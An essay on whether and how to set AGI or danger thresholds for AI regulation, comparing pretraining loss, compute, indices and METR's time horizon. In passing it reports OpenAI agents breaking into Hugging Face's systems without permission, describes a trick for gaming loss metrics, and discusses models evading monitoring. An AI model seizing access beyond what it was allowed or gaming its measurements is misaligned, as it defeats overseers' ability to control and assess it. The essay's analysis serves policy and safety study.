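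Greg Brockman's "AGI era" resembles an event in this sense. The day after GPT-6 Astra launched, the education writer Bauschard (2026) defended this kind of claim in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*. He wrote that an era "does not begin when a standards committee votes" and would judge instead by whether AI has started to change how institutions and markets work. He admitted that such a claim is harder to disprove than a claim that Astra passed a test. Historians can tolerate that difficulty, but a company could not tell whether it was complying with a law that took effect "in the AGI era".

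### Why AGI may not be a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil in May 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast AGI with a real milestone, the Manhattan Project's nuclear weapon. They point out that nobody could doubt the project had succeeded, because a nuclear weapon explodes, and that its use immediately affected the war and world politics. They expect the arrival of AGI to be neither obvious nor immediately important.

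Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it won't be obvious when AGI has been reached, because every kind of definition fails as a test. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its impact, but whether a system outperforms people at most paid work depends on the world as well as on the system. An AI can't do a medical researcher's job, however capable it is, if society doesn't let it run large medical experiments on people. Other definitions require humanlike understanding, which is hard to observe, and engineers keep building systems that pass substitute tests, such as the Turing test, without that understanding. Definitions based on benchmark scores encourage developers to aim at the benchmark. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can meaningfully identify AGI only in retrospect, after seeing what it did.

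They also doubt that its arrival would require anyone to act. Electricity and computing took decades to spread because businesses had to develop products, train workers and reorganise. On safety, they distinguish *capability*, which is what a system can do, from *power*, which is what its surroundings allow it to do, such as ordering materials or directing experiments. They argue that no level of capability marks the point at which humanity loses control, because people decide how much power to give a system.

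The events of September 2026 support much of this. Two executives announced that AGI had arrived, experts disagreed about whether they were right, and nobody had to do anything differently. But the argument about power now looks weaker. In July of that year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had given them the power to do so. A sufficiently capable system can take access that people meant to withhold, so capability alone can be a reason for precautions.

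Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for the possibility that AI might speed up its own development without limit, and they want early warning systems for this. They say definitions of AGI don't capture it, since a system could be AGI without being close to improving itself, or the reverse. Yoshua Bengio, now a member of the EU's scientific panel, takes a similar position on other dangers. In February 2026 he argued that AI's "jagged intelligence", strong at some tasks and weak at others, makes AGI a poor description of the next breakthrough. He also warned that AI might already have dangerous capabilities, which scientists need to evaluate carefully, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). One can therefore reject AGI as a threshold and still want thresholds for particular dangers.

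Sam Altman has moved towards the same view of AGI. In January 2025 he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build it, but by that summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term", as Goldman reported in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* (2025). Shortly before Astra's launch, he called it an "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, though he also thought that AGI was "sort of" here or at least close. He said that a declaration would have no significance and that people at OpenAI talked much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence", Information Age reports.

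Toby Walsh agreed with Altman's description but remarked that AGI is "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which has to keep raising money. Altman also has an interest in describing progress as a ramp, because a ramp has no point at which his company would have to stop. He may still be right, but the case against a single line needs better support than his opinion.

### A scale without equal units

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, gives a more technical reason to doubt that anyone can measure progress towards a line. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is an *interval scale*, on which every unit represents the same amount. Celsius is an interval scale, because warming a room from 10 to 15 degrees is the same increase as warming it from 15 to 20. By contrast, a student who gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test is probably better at maths than one who gets 4, but calling the first student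 50% better would be absurd. Similarly, the step from 80% to 90% on an AI benchmark might represent a huge advance or a trivial one.

Combining many benchmarks into one index doesn't solve the problem. The research group Epoch AI calculates its index on the assumption that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve. If α is 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, a model that scores 50% is level with it, and one that scores 88% is two units above. But those distances come from the curve, and Epoch chose the curve by convention. A clipped straight line fits the data about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis concedes that the overall picture would change little. A more serious problem is that Epoch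 assumes the same shape of curve for every benchmark, and Lewis doubts that this is true.

Progress looks fairly steady on Epoch's index but explosive on another popular measure, METR's *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. It was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability rose in proportion to time horizon, that single update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis sees no way to establish which picture is right.

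If Lewis is correct, nobody can meaningfully claim that a company is halfway to AGI. But a threshold can work without equal units, as long as people can put systems in order and tell which ones are above the line. Lewis accepts that scores roughly preserve order. His own example of exams shows that this can be enough, since examiners turn marks into passes and fails without knowing whether the step from 40 to 50 represents as much learning as the step from 50 to 60.

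The argument is stronger against early warning thresholds, which are set below a dangerous level to leave time to act. An official who sets the warning ten points below the dangerous level can't tell from the scale whether those ten points amount to a year of progress or a week.

Two models can usually be ranked on a narrow skill, such as finding flaws in software. Ranking them on general ability is harder because one may be better at coding and the other at biology, and their order then depends on how much weight each subject gets. Lewis points out that adding hard coding tests to an index can improve the standing of a model that is good at coding. For hard questions about AI, he recommends looking at specifics. On cybersecurity, for example, people could track the number of incidents, the price of insurance and the results of cyber tests.

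### Levels instead of a line

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to replace the single line. Their paper, *Levels of AGI*, rates systems by comparing them with people, and separately classifies them as narrow or general.

| Level | Standard | Narrow system placed there in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
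| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The Go program AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

Among general systems, "Levels of AGI" placed ChatGPT and its rivals at "emerging" and left every higher level empty. Those ratings are now historical, but the design is still useful. Its percentiles rank systems against people, so they don't require equal units and withstand Lewis's objection.

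Separating breadth from skill also clears up some disputes about when AGI arrives. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that the first large language models were already general, although they were barely articulate. By his standard, AGI arrived years before Astra. The AGI pioneer Joscha Bach thinks it has not arrived, because a truly intelligent system would learn from far less data. Musser reports both views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, along with a remark by another pioneer, Ben Goertzel, that "the human level is an arbitrary point". With a graded scheme, people could agree that early language models were general but unskilled without settling which of them deserved the name AGI.

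Morris and her colleagues also graded autonomy, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that acts by itself. The same model can be at several levels, depending on how people use it. This grading is similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power. It allows different rules for a model that answers questions and the same model running a company's computers.

But levels replace one boundary with five, and somebody still has to decide which tasks count and which skilled adults to compare the system with. A model could also be a virtuoso at mathematics but only competent at planning, and one overall level would hide the strength that might worry a regulator. A separate level for each ability would be more informative.

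### Vague boundaries and useful lines

Some boundaries are more reasonable than others even when none is natural. Nobody matures suddenly at 18, and some 16-year-olds have better judgement than some 30-year-olds, yet most countries set the voting age at 18. Austria's choice of 16 is also defensible, but 6 or 60 would be ridiculous. When a change is gradual, lawmakers can choose a line from within a reasonable range because they need a rule that everyone can apply.

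Musser writes that the only reason to draw a precise line around AGI is that people "have decided enough is enough". He means this as a comment on how far the term's meaning has slipped, but it can also be a good reason for a lawmaker to draw one. Lawmakers can choose a line without first finding it in nature, as geologists did when they set the start of the Devonian.

Legal ages also work because everybody measures age in the same way. AI capability has no such agreed measure, so a line may be reasonable in principle and still fail because testers disagree about which systems have crossed it. Countries also set different legal ages for different activities, such as driving at 17 in Britain and drinking at 21 in the United States, because each rule addresses a different risk. By this comparison, a threshold for cyber or biology capabilities makes sense, but a general declaration of AGI would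 not settle any particular question.

### What a regulator could do instead

A regulator who accepts that capability is a continuum still has to decide whether a company may release a model next month. The best approach is to break that decision into smaller ones. Companies would report results for each important ability at regular intervals, whether or not they thought anything had changed, and their duties would grow as the results rose. At low levels, a company might only file its results. At higher levels, it would have to admit outside testers, then tighten its security, then restrict the riskiest uses to customers it had checked.

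Parts of this already exist. Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a schedule, and OpenAI released Astra with strict cyber safeguards and planned to loosen them for some users after testing the model with partners. A law could require every developer to take such steps.

Duties that increase in steps make a mistake less harmful. When a ban depends on one score, a company has a strong incentive to finish just below it, and a regulator who misjudges the score either stops a safe product or lets a dangerous one through. If crossing a level only adds another round of outside testing, the company and the regulator have less reason to dispute the result. The benefit has limits, since Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed so much that they could have led to classifications several levels apart.

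The duties should also rise in steps rather than by a formula. A rule that doubled a company's security spending whenever its score doubled would treat the score as a quantity with equal units, and Lewis argues that nobody has such a measure. Ordered steps avoid this problem, but each step is a threshold, so a regulator who uses them will declare more lines than before.

Some decisions can't be made in stages. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can copy them, so the release can't be undone. A purely gradual system also makes it easy never to refuse a release. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the last, so the company can always argue that the increase is too small to justify a refusal, but after twenty releases the total increase may be very large.

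A regulator therefore needs a firm limit for irreversible steps, even though its exact position is partly a matter of choice. Narayanan and Kapoor's own exception supports the same conclusion, because an early warning system for self-improving AI needs a level that triggers a warning, and somebody has to choose what the system measures.

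## Which measurement should mark the boundary

Any limit on AI capability needs a measurement, and in late 2026 two leading companies disagreed publicly about which to use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss, a quantity from the first stage of a model's training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Twelve days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. By his figures, a limit on loss alone could have stopped a weaker model and let a stronger one through.

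A marker for an AI threshold must track what people care about, so that systems past the line are more dangerous, or more general, than those before it. It must give the same reading whoever takes it, and early enough for someone to act. A company must not be able to change the reading without changing the system's abilities. Geologists have chosen markers badly at least twice, even though their task is easier. A fossil doesn't need to be important to mark a boundary, nobody profits from moving the boundary, and there is no deadline.

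### Two fossils that turned up too low

In 1990, IUGS ratified a point in a hillside at La Serre, in southern France, as the start of the Carboniferous period. The marker is the first appearance of the conodont *Siphonodella sulcata*. Conodonts were small eel-like animals that usually left only their teeth. Geologists believed the layers at La Serre recorded an older species evolving into this one. When they sampled the section again in the 2000s, they found *S. sulcata* about half a metre below the ratified point, just above a change in the sediment. The species may have arrived there with new conditions, long after it evolved elsewhere. Specialists also disagreed about how to tell the two species apart, so two experts could reach different conclusions about the age of the same tooth. A group of Devonian and Carboniferous specialists began looking for a better marker in 2008 and was still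 looking more than a decade later.

The base of the Cambrian, at Fortune Head in Newfoundland, has a similar problem. Its marker is *Treptichnus pedum*, a branching burrow that a worm-like animal dug in the seabed. IUGS ratified the point in 1992, and in 2001 geologists reported the same burrows about four metres below it. The Cambrian still begins at the ratified point, but a geologist who finds the lowest burrow in another cliff can no longer assume it is the same age as the Newfoundland point.

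In both cases the lowest known fossil was only the lowest that anyone had found. Likewise, the first AI model known to have an ability is only the first in which testers noticed it. But a geological boundary remains if its fossil marker fails, because the point in the rock is still there. An AI threshold has no such point apart from the measurement, so if people lose confidence in the measurement, they lose the threshold too.

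### Loss and perplexity

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. In reinforcement learning, developers reward it for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as they want. Pretraining loss is the model's average prediction error after the first stage, on text it did not see in training.

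Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token, testers look up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, reverse the sign and average the results. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. Its loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3, or about 0.92, and its perplexity is about 2.5. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. The values OpenAI published are losses, though people often use "perplexity" for either number.

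### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki argues that most of the techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict text. If that is right, better prediction should improve many abilities, including some nobody has thought to test. Task benchmarks become less useful as models master them, but developers can keep measuring loss, the model's prediction error, in the same way for years.

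He published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main values and the abilities he associated with each. The perplexities below follow from the formula.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Associated abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
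| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Current models | Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | About 0.76 | 2.1 | Solutions to long-standing mathematical problems |
| None yet | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but he expects them to change the field |

Pachocki proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, and would then agree on the next limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He considers this urgent because, when OpenAI's staff switched to a model with a loss near 0.76, solutions to open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single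 chat thread. He thinks a similar burst could happen in AI research as early as 2027.

Loss has recently been falling much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. A limit therefore can't provide a fixed amount of warning, and whoever sets one would have to keep checking how fast loss is falling.

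The size of the acceleration is somewhat uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its sample of unseen code is small. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a commentary that collects experts' reactions, says Ord's explanation is probably wrong but does not rule it out.

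Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea on 30 November, calling perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They wanted developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

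### What loss does not show

Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His first objection to using loss to set a limit is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, which now produces much of the improvement in models.

His evidence combines OpenAI's losses with the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates the figures:

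| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 22 points on the index but have almost the same loss. If developers had agreed not to release models with a loss below 0.89, they would have held back GPT-4.5 and released o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses, but score 130, 133 and 140.

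Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. This seriously limits the use of loss to mark a danger threshold. Although a low loss is a good reason to suspect that a model is dangerous, a high loss is no reason to think it is safe, because later training could have added the dangerous ability.

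These numbers rule out a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki wanted to use "other measurements" as well. He had already conceded that reasoning techniques greatly improve models without lowering their perplexity. He also acknowledged that loss values cannot be compared across companies, that loss does not measure ability at particular tasks, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Near that minimum, a tiny reduction in loss could correspond to a large jump in ability.

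Outsiders also can't fully check the AECI. It draws on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones, according to an online reference entry titled *Epoch AI*. But public data support Kaplan on the main point. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a one-off jump in performance when reasoning models appeared, followed by progress two to three times as fast as in other models. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so anyone relying on loss would have missed most of the progress.

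### How to cheat, and how to be wrong honestly

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. Changes to the training method could do this at almost no cost, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how a company could make a capable model score badly on perplexity. Suppose the company builds a model that gives every token containing the letter Z a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite, however good it is at everything else. Anyone would notice this trick, but a company could find subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model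 a little further to bring out hidden abilities.

Even an honest company can accidentally change its model's loss by switching tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, because loss is an average per token. If a model's errors on a passage add up to 180, its loss is 0.90 when the tokenizer makes 200 tokens and 1.00 when it makes 180. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports concern that the published graph may not correct for it. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this problem. A company that stopped training its models to predict one token at a time would be harder to rule on, because the change might be a trick or simply a better method.

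The readings will also differ between companies as long as each uses its own text. Kaplan compares only the shapes of the two companies' curves, not their heights. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set. The technical part is probably easy, but the third party would have to decide what text to include and keep it secret from every developer. OpenAI measured loss on code, but a model that predicts code well may be much worse at predicting a laboratory protocol.

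### Whether a limit would push companies somewhere worse

The third objection is that a limit covering only pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of teaching a model to pursue the wrong things. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the artificial tasks in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that companies could also use the time to find better ways of training.

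Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused methods an *overhang*. If a company later broke the agreement, or a rival stole its methods, progress could jump suddenly. They also suspect that existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone. They still support the proposal because it would gain some time and give developers a standard to improve. But they want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, and would prefer to restrict the search for better training methods as well.

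Alongside loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to verify the results. He connects this to a proposal from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait a set number of days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.

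A model's ability to evade monitors or accelerate research is much closer to the harms people fear than its ability to predict text. But these abilities are harder to measure consistently, and METR and Anthropic already disagree about research acceleration. Testers also need a finished model to measure them, whereas developers can track loss during training. A fall in loss past an agreed level would therefore be a good reason to start testing and tighten security, and the direct tests could then decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. A loss above that level should never excuse a company from testing.

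### Other candidates

Compute, capabilities indices and METR's time horizon are the main alternatives. *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, October 2025) also proposes a cognitive score for AGI. None of these measurements satisfies all four requirements.

| Measure | What it tracks | Same reading everywhere? | Hard to manipulate? | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Text prediction, before later training | Only with shared text and a correction for tokenizers | Only with auditors | During training |
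| Training compute | Resources used | Mostly, if companies count alike | Fairly, if someone checks the count | Before training |
| Capabilities index | Average benchmark performance | Only with the same benchmarks and set-up | Not very | After training |
| Time horizon | Mostly software work | Only with the same tasks and set-up | Fairly, if the tasks stay secret | After training, until the tasks run out |
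| Cognitive score | Breadth of human-like abilities | Only with the same tests and set-up | Not very | After training |

A company can calculate compute before it trains a model, which is why the EU uses it as a presumption. But compute is becoming a worse guide to capability because, as Epoch AI explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less of it. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The July version of the FRONTIER Act used that figure as its threshold, so it would not have covered most of these models. Outsiders could not have been relied on to notice the gap, because public estimates of the models' compute had typically been too high. Compute has one advantage over loss, which is that a regulator can include the operations spent on reinforcement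 learning.

Indices measure the finished model, but with a wide margin of error. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154 on its public index, with a range of 151.5 to 158.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so the range for Gemini 3 Pro is about a third as wide as the gap between those two models. If a law set the threshold at 155, nobody could say with confidence whether Gemini 3 Pro had crossed it.

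The choice of benchmarks also affects the measured trend. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on its main index, on METR's time horizon and on an index of mathematics tests. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. A regulator worried about biology would learn little from an index that rises mainly because models have improved at mathematics.

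METR's time horizon is easier to interpret because its unit is human working time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. David Rein, who helped develop the method, discusses it in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026). The tasks come mostly from software engineering, so the measure suits a threshold for automated AI research better than one for biological weapons.

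But to find a model's horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs tasks long enough for the model to fail. If the model succeeds at nearly all of them, METR has to extrapolate or report only a minimum. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. KIberblick reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. At that rate, models with a 12-hour horizon would give way within a year to models with a 120-hour one. A typical task at the boundary would then take a person three working weeks, and METR would have to pay several people to complete it before testing any model. METR might therefore be unable to test for a threshold set at a long horizon just when the test was needed.

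Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and hearing, each worth a tenth of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with almost nothing for storing long-term memories. The score is a better marker for AGI than loss or compute because it measures breadth directly. It would be a poor marker for a danger level, since a model could gain ten points from better hearing and become no better at attacking a network. The total can also hide a serious weakness. A system that had full marks for everything except storing new memories would score 90% but be useless for many jobs.

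### The test set-up is part of the marker

A further difficulty with all tests of finished models is that scores can depend on the harness used to run the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher figure. ARC Prize's summary leads with the lower one and adds that the run cost $26,000.

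The two runs also differed in the reasoning effort ARC Prize requested, with the standard harness set to maximum and the other to high, according to an EconoTimes report of October 2026. Astra therefore did better on the lower setting, which suggests that the preserved reasoning made the difference. The gap persists with newer models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100%, but only with the special set-up.

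OpenAI had discovered how much this mattered before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's surprise in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. One setting preserved the model's reasoning, and the other condensed older material so that the model could keep working. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with both settings on. The model already had the ability, so a panel that relied on the official score would have put too late a date on when the ability emerged.

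A marker such as "80% on ARC-AGI-3" is incomplete unless it also specifies the harness, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts, the tools and the budget. Geologists similarly define the start of the Holocene by a depth in a particular ice core, not simply by "the warming".

Which ARC-AGI-3 set-up is right depends on the purpose. A standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, because no model gets help designed for it. For a danger level, testers should use the set-up that gets the most out of the model, since an attacker would look for it too. They should also record the cost, because many more people can afford an attack that takes $26,000 of computing than one that takes $26 million. For AGI, the panel would have to decide beforehand whether memory supplied by outside software counts as the system's own. Hendrycks and colleagues' score depends heavily on that decision, because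 the models they tested did worst on memory.

### What would settle the choice

The best marker for a danger level is the one that most accurately predicts the dangerous ability in models that were not used to choose it. A panel that wants a marker for breaking into well-defended systems could start by testing older models' cyber abilities directly, as OpenAI's experts did when they had Astra attack a browser. It would record each model's loss, compute, index score and time horizon, and work out a rule for predicting the attack results from each measure. It would then write down what each rule predicts for newer models, preferably from different companies, before anyone tests them.

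Epoch AI already uses this approach to compare trends over time. It fits eight kinds of curve to the earlier models, checks how well each predicts scores over the next six months, then adds another model and repeats the process. Several curves often predicted about equally well, so the approach may not identify a single best one.

Neither side in the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic has passed such a test. Pachocki matched losses to abilities only after the abilities had appeared, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which would appear at which loss. Kaplan's figures show that loss is a poor guide to the AECI, but the AECI is another candidate marker, an average of benchmarks rather than a danger in itself. Even a good summary of general ability may be a bad predictor of a particular harm.

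Almost every measure of AI has improved since 2023, so almost any of them will seem to predict almost any ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) found a related problem with tests of AI safety, many of which correlated strongly with general capability and so revealed little about safety in particular. A panel would therefore learn most from models that the candidate measures rank differently. Loss, for example, ranks GPT-4.5 above o3, while the AECI ranks them the other way round. If testers gave both models the same set of software flaws to exploit, the result would favour one measure over the other. One such pair would prove little, but a dozen from several companies would be much better evidence than another demonstration that a measure and an ability both rose over time.

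The best measurement will probably differ from one danger to another. Time horizon might be a good predictor of whether a model can automate research but a poor predictor of whether it can help with biological weapons. The panel should also consider the kind of mistake each measurement makes, because one that is slightly wrong about every model may be safer than one that is usually exact but occasionally misses a dangerous model.

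Even a marker that passes will not stay reliable indefinitely. If a limit depended on pretraining loss, companies would have a strong reason to manipulate it, which they did not have while it was a private research statistic. A panel would need to repeat the direct tests with each new generation of models and replace the marker once its predictions began to fail.

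## How strong the evidence must be, and who must supply it

A panel that has agreed on a marker must still decide how sure it needs to be that a system has reached that marker. It must also decide who has to provide the evidence, since the company that built the system holds most of it. Both problems arose in the second half of 2026, when Anthropic and the evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Their estimates were nearly the same, but Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not reached its threshold, while METR thought it plausibly had.

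### A threshold at double speed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes an early warning threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company can meet it in two ways. It can have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace at which its models improve, which the policy defines as two years of progress at the baseline rate within one year.

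Anthropic has to compare the current pace of progress with what it would expect if AI contributed little to research, and with the fastest extended progress it has observed without such help. It must be plausible that automation explains a substantial part of the doubling in pace, because more staff or computing power could also speed up progress. The trend must also seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues. Each condition leaves a lot to the judgement of whoever applies it.

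Anthropic says the current version of its policy took effect on 8 July 2026, one week before the cut-off date for its August risk report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he expects any leading laboratory to modify its threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The new definition is better because it is more specific, but Anthropic adopted it when the result was already close.

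In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less sure in the private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR was right, because nobody can measure the pace of research precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and readers of the public version could easily have assumed that the speed-up was well below two.

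### The evidence METR saw

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not ask to try those models themselves.

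Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applied to well-specified tasks, whose results testers can grade clearly. METR said that a speedup nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. The main public evidence was the trend in the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index.

| Estimate | Speed-up |
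|---|---|
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private August report | 1.97 |
| AECI trend since October 2025, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI trend under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same analysis with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October | About 2 |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 when it tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'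 models.

The baseline is another weakness. Anthropic progressed rather slowly for a time before late 2025, which may make its later progress look faster. METR's headline figure compares that later progress with an average, whereas the policy specifies a comparison with the fastest extended period without much help from AI. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year on average before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards. The speed-up over the average is 1.9. If the index rose by 12 points a year during the fastest period, the speed-up over that period is less than 1.6.

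METR also had to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI. It was somewhat confident in ruling out faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on this, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest cause.

Researchers' impressions of their own productivity are a poor guide to the pace of progress. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model to show how the overall pace of progress could still only double. Capability grows through more computing power and better software. If each normally supplies half the progress, and computing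 power grows no faster than before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. Software progress needs researchers' labour and computing for experiments. If those matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because researchers make the easiest discoveries first.

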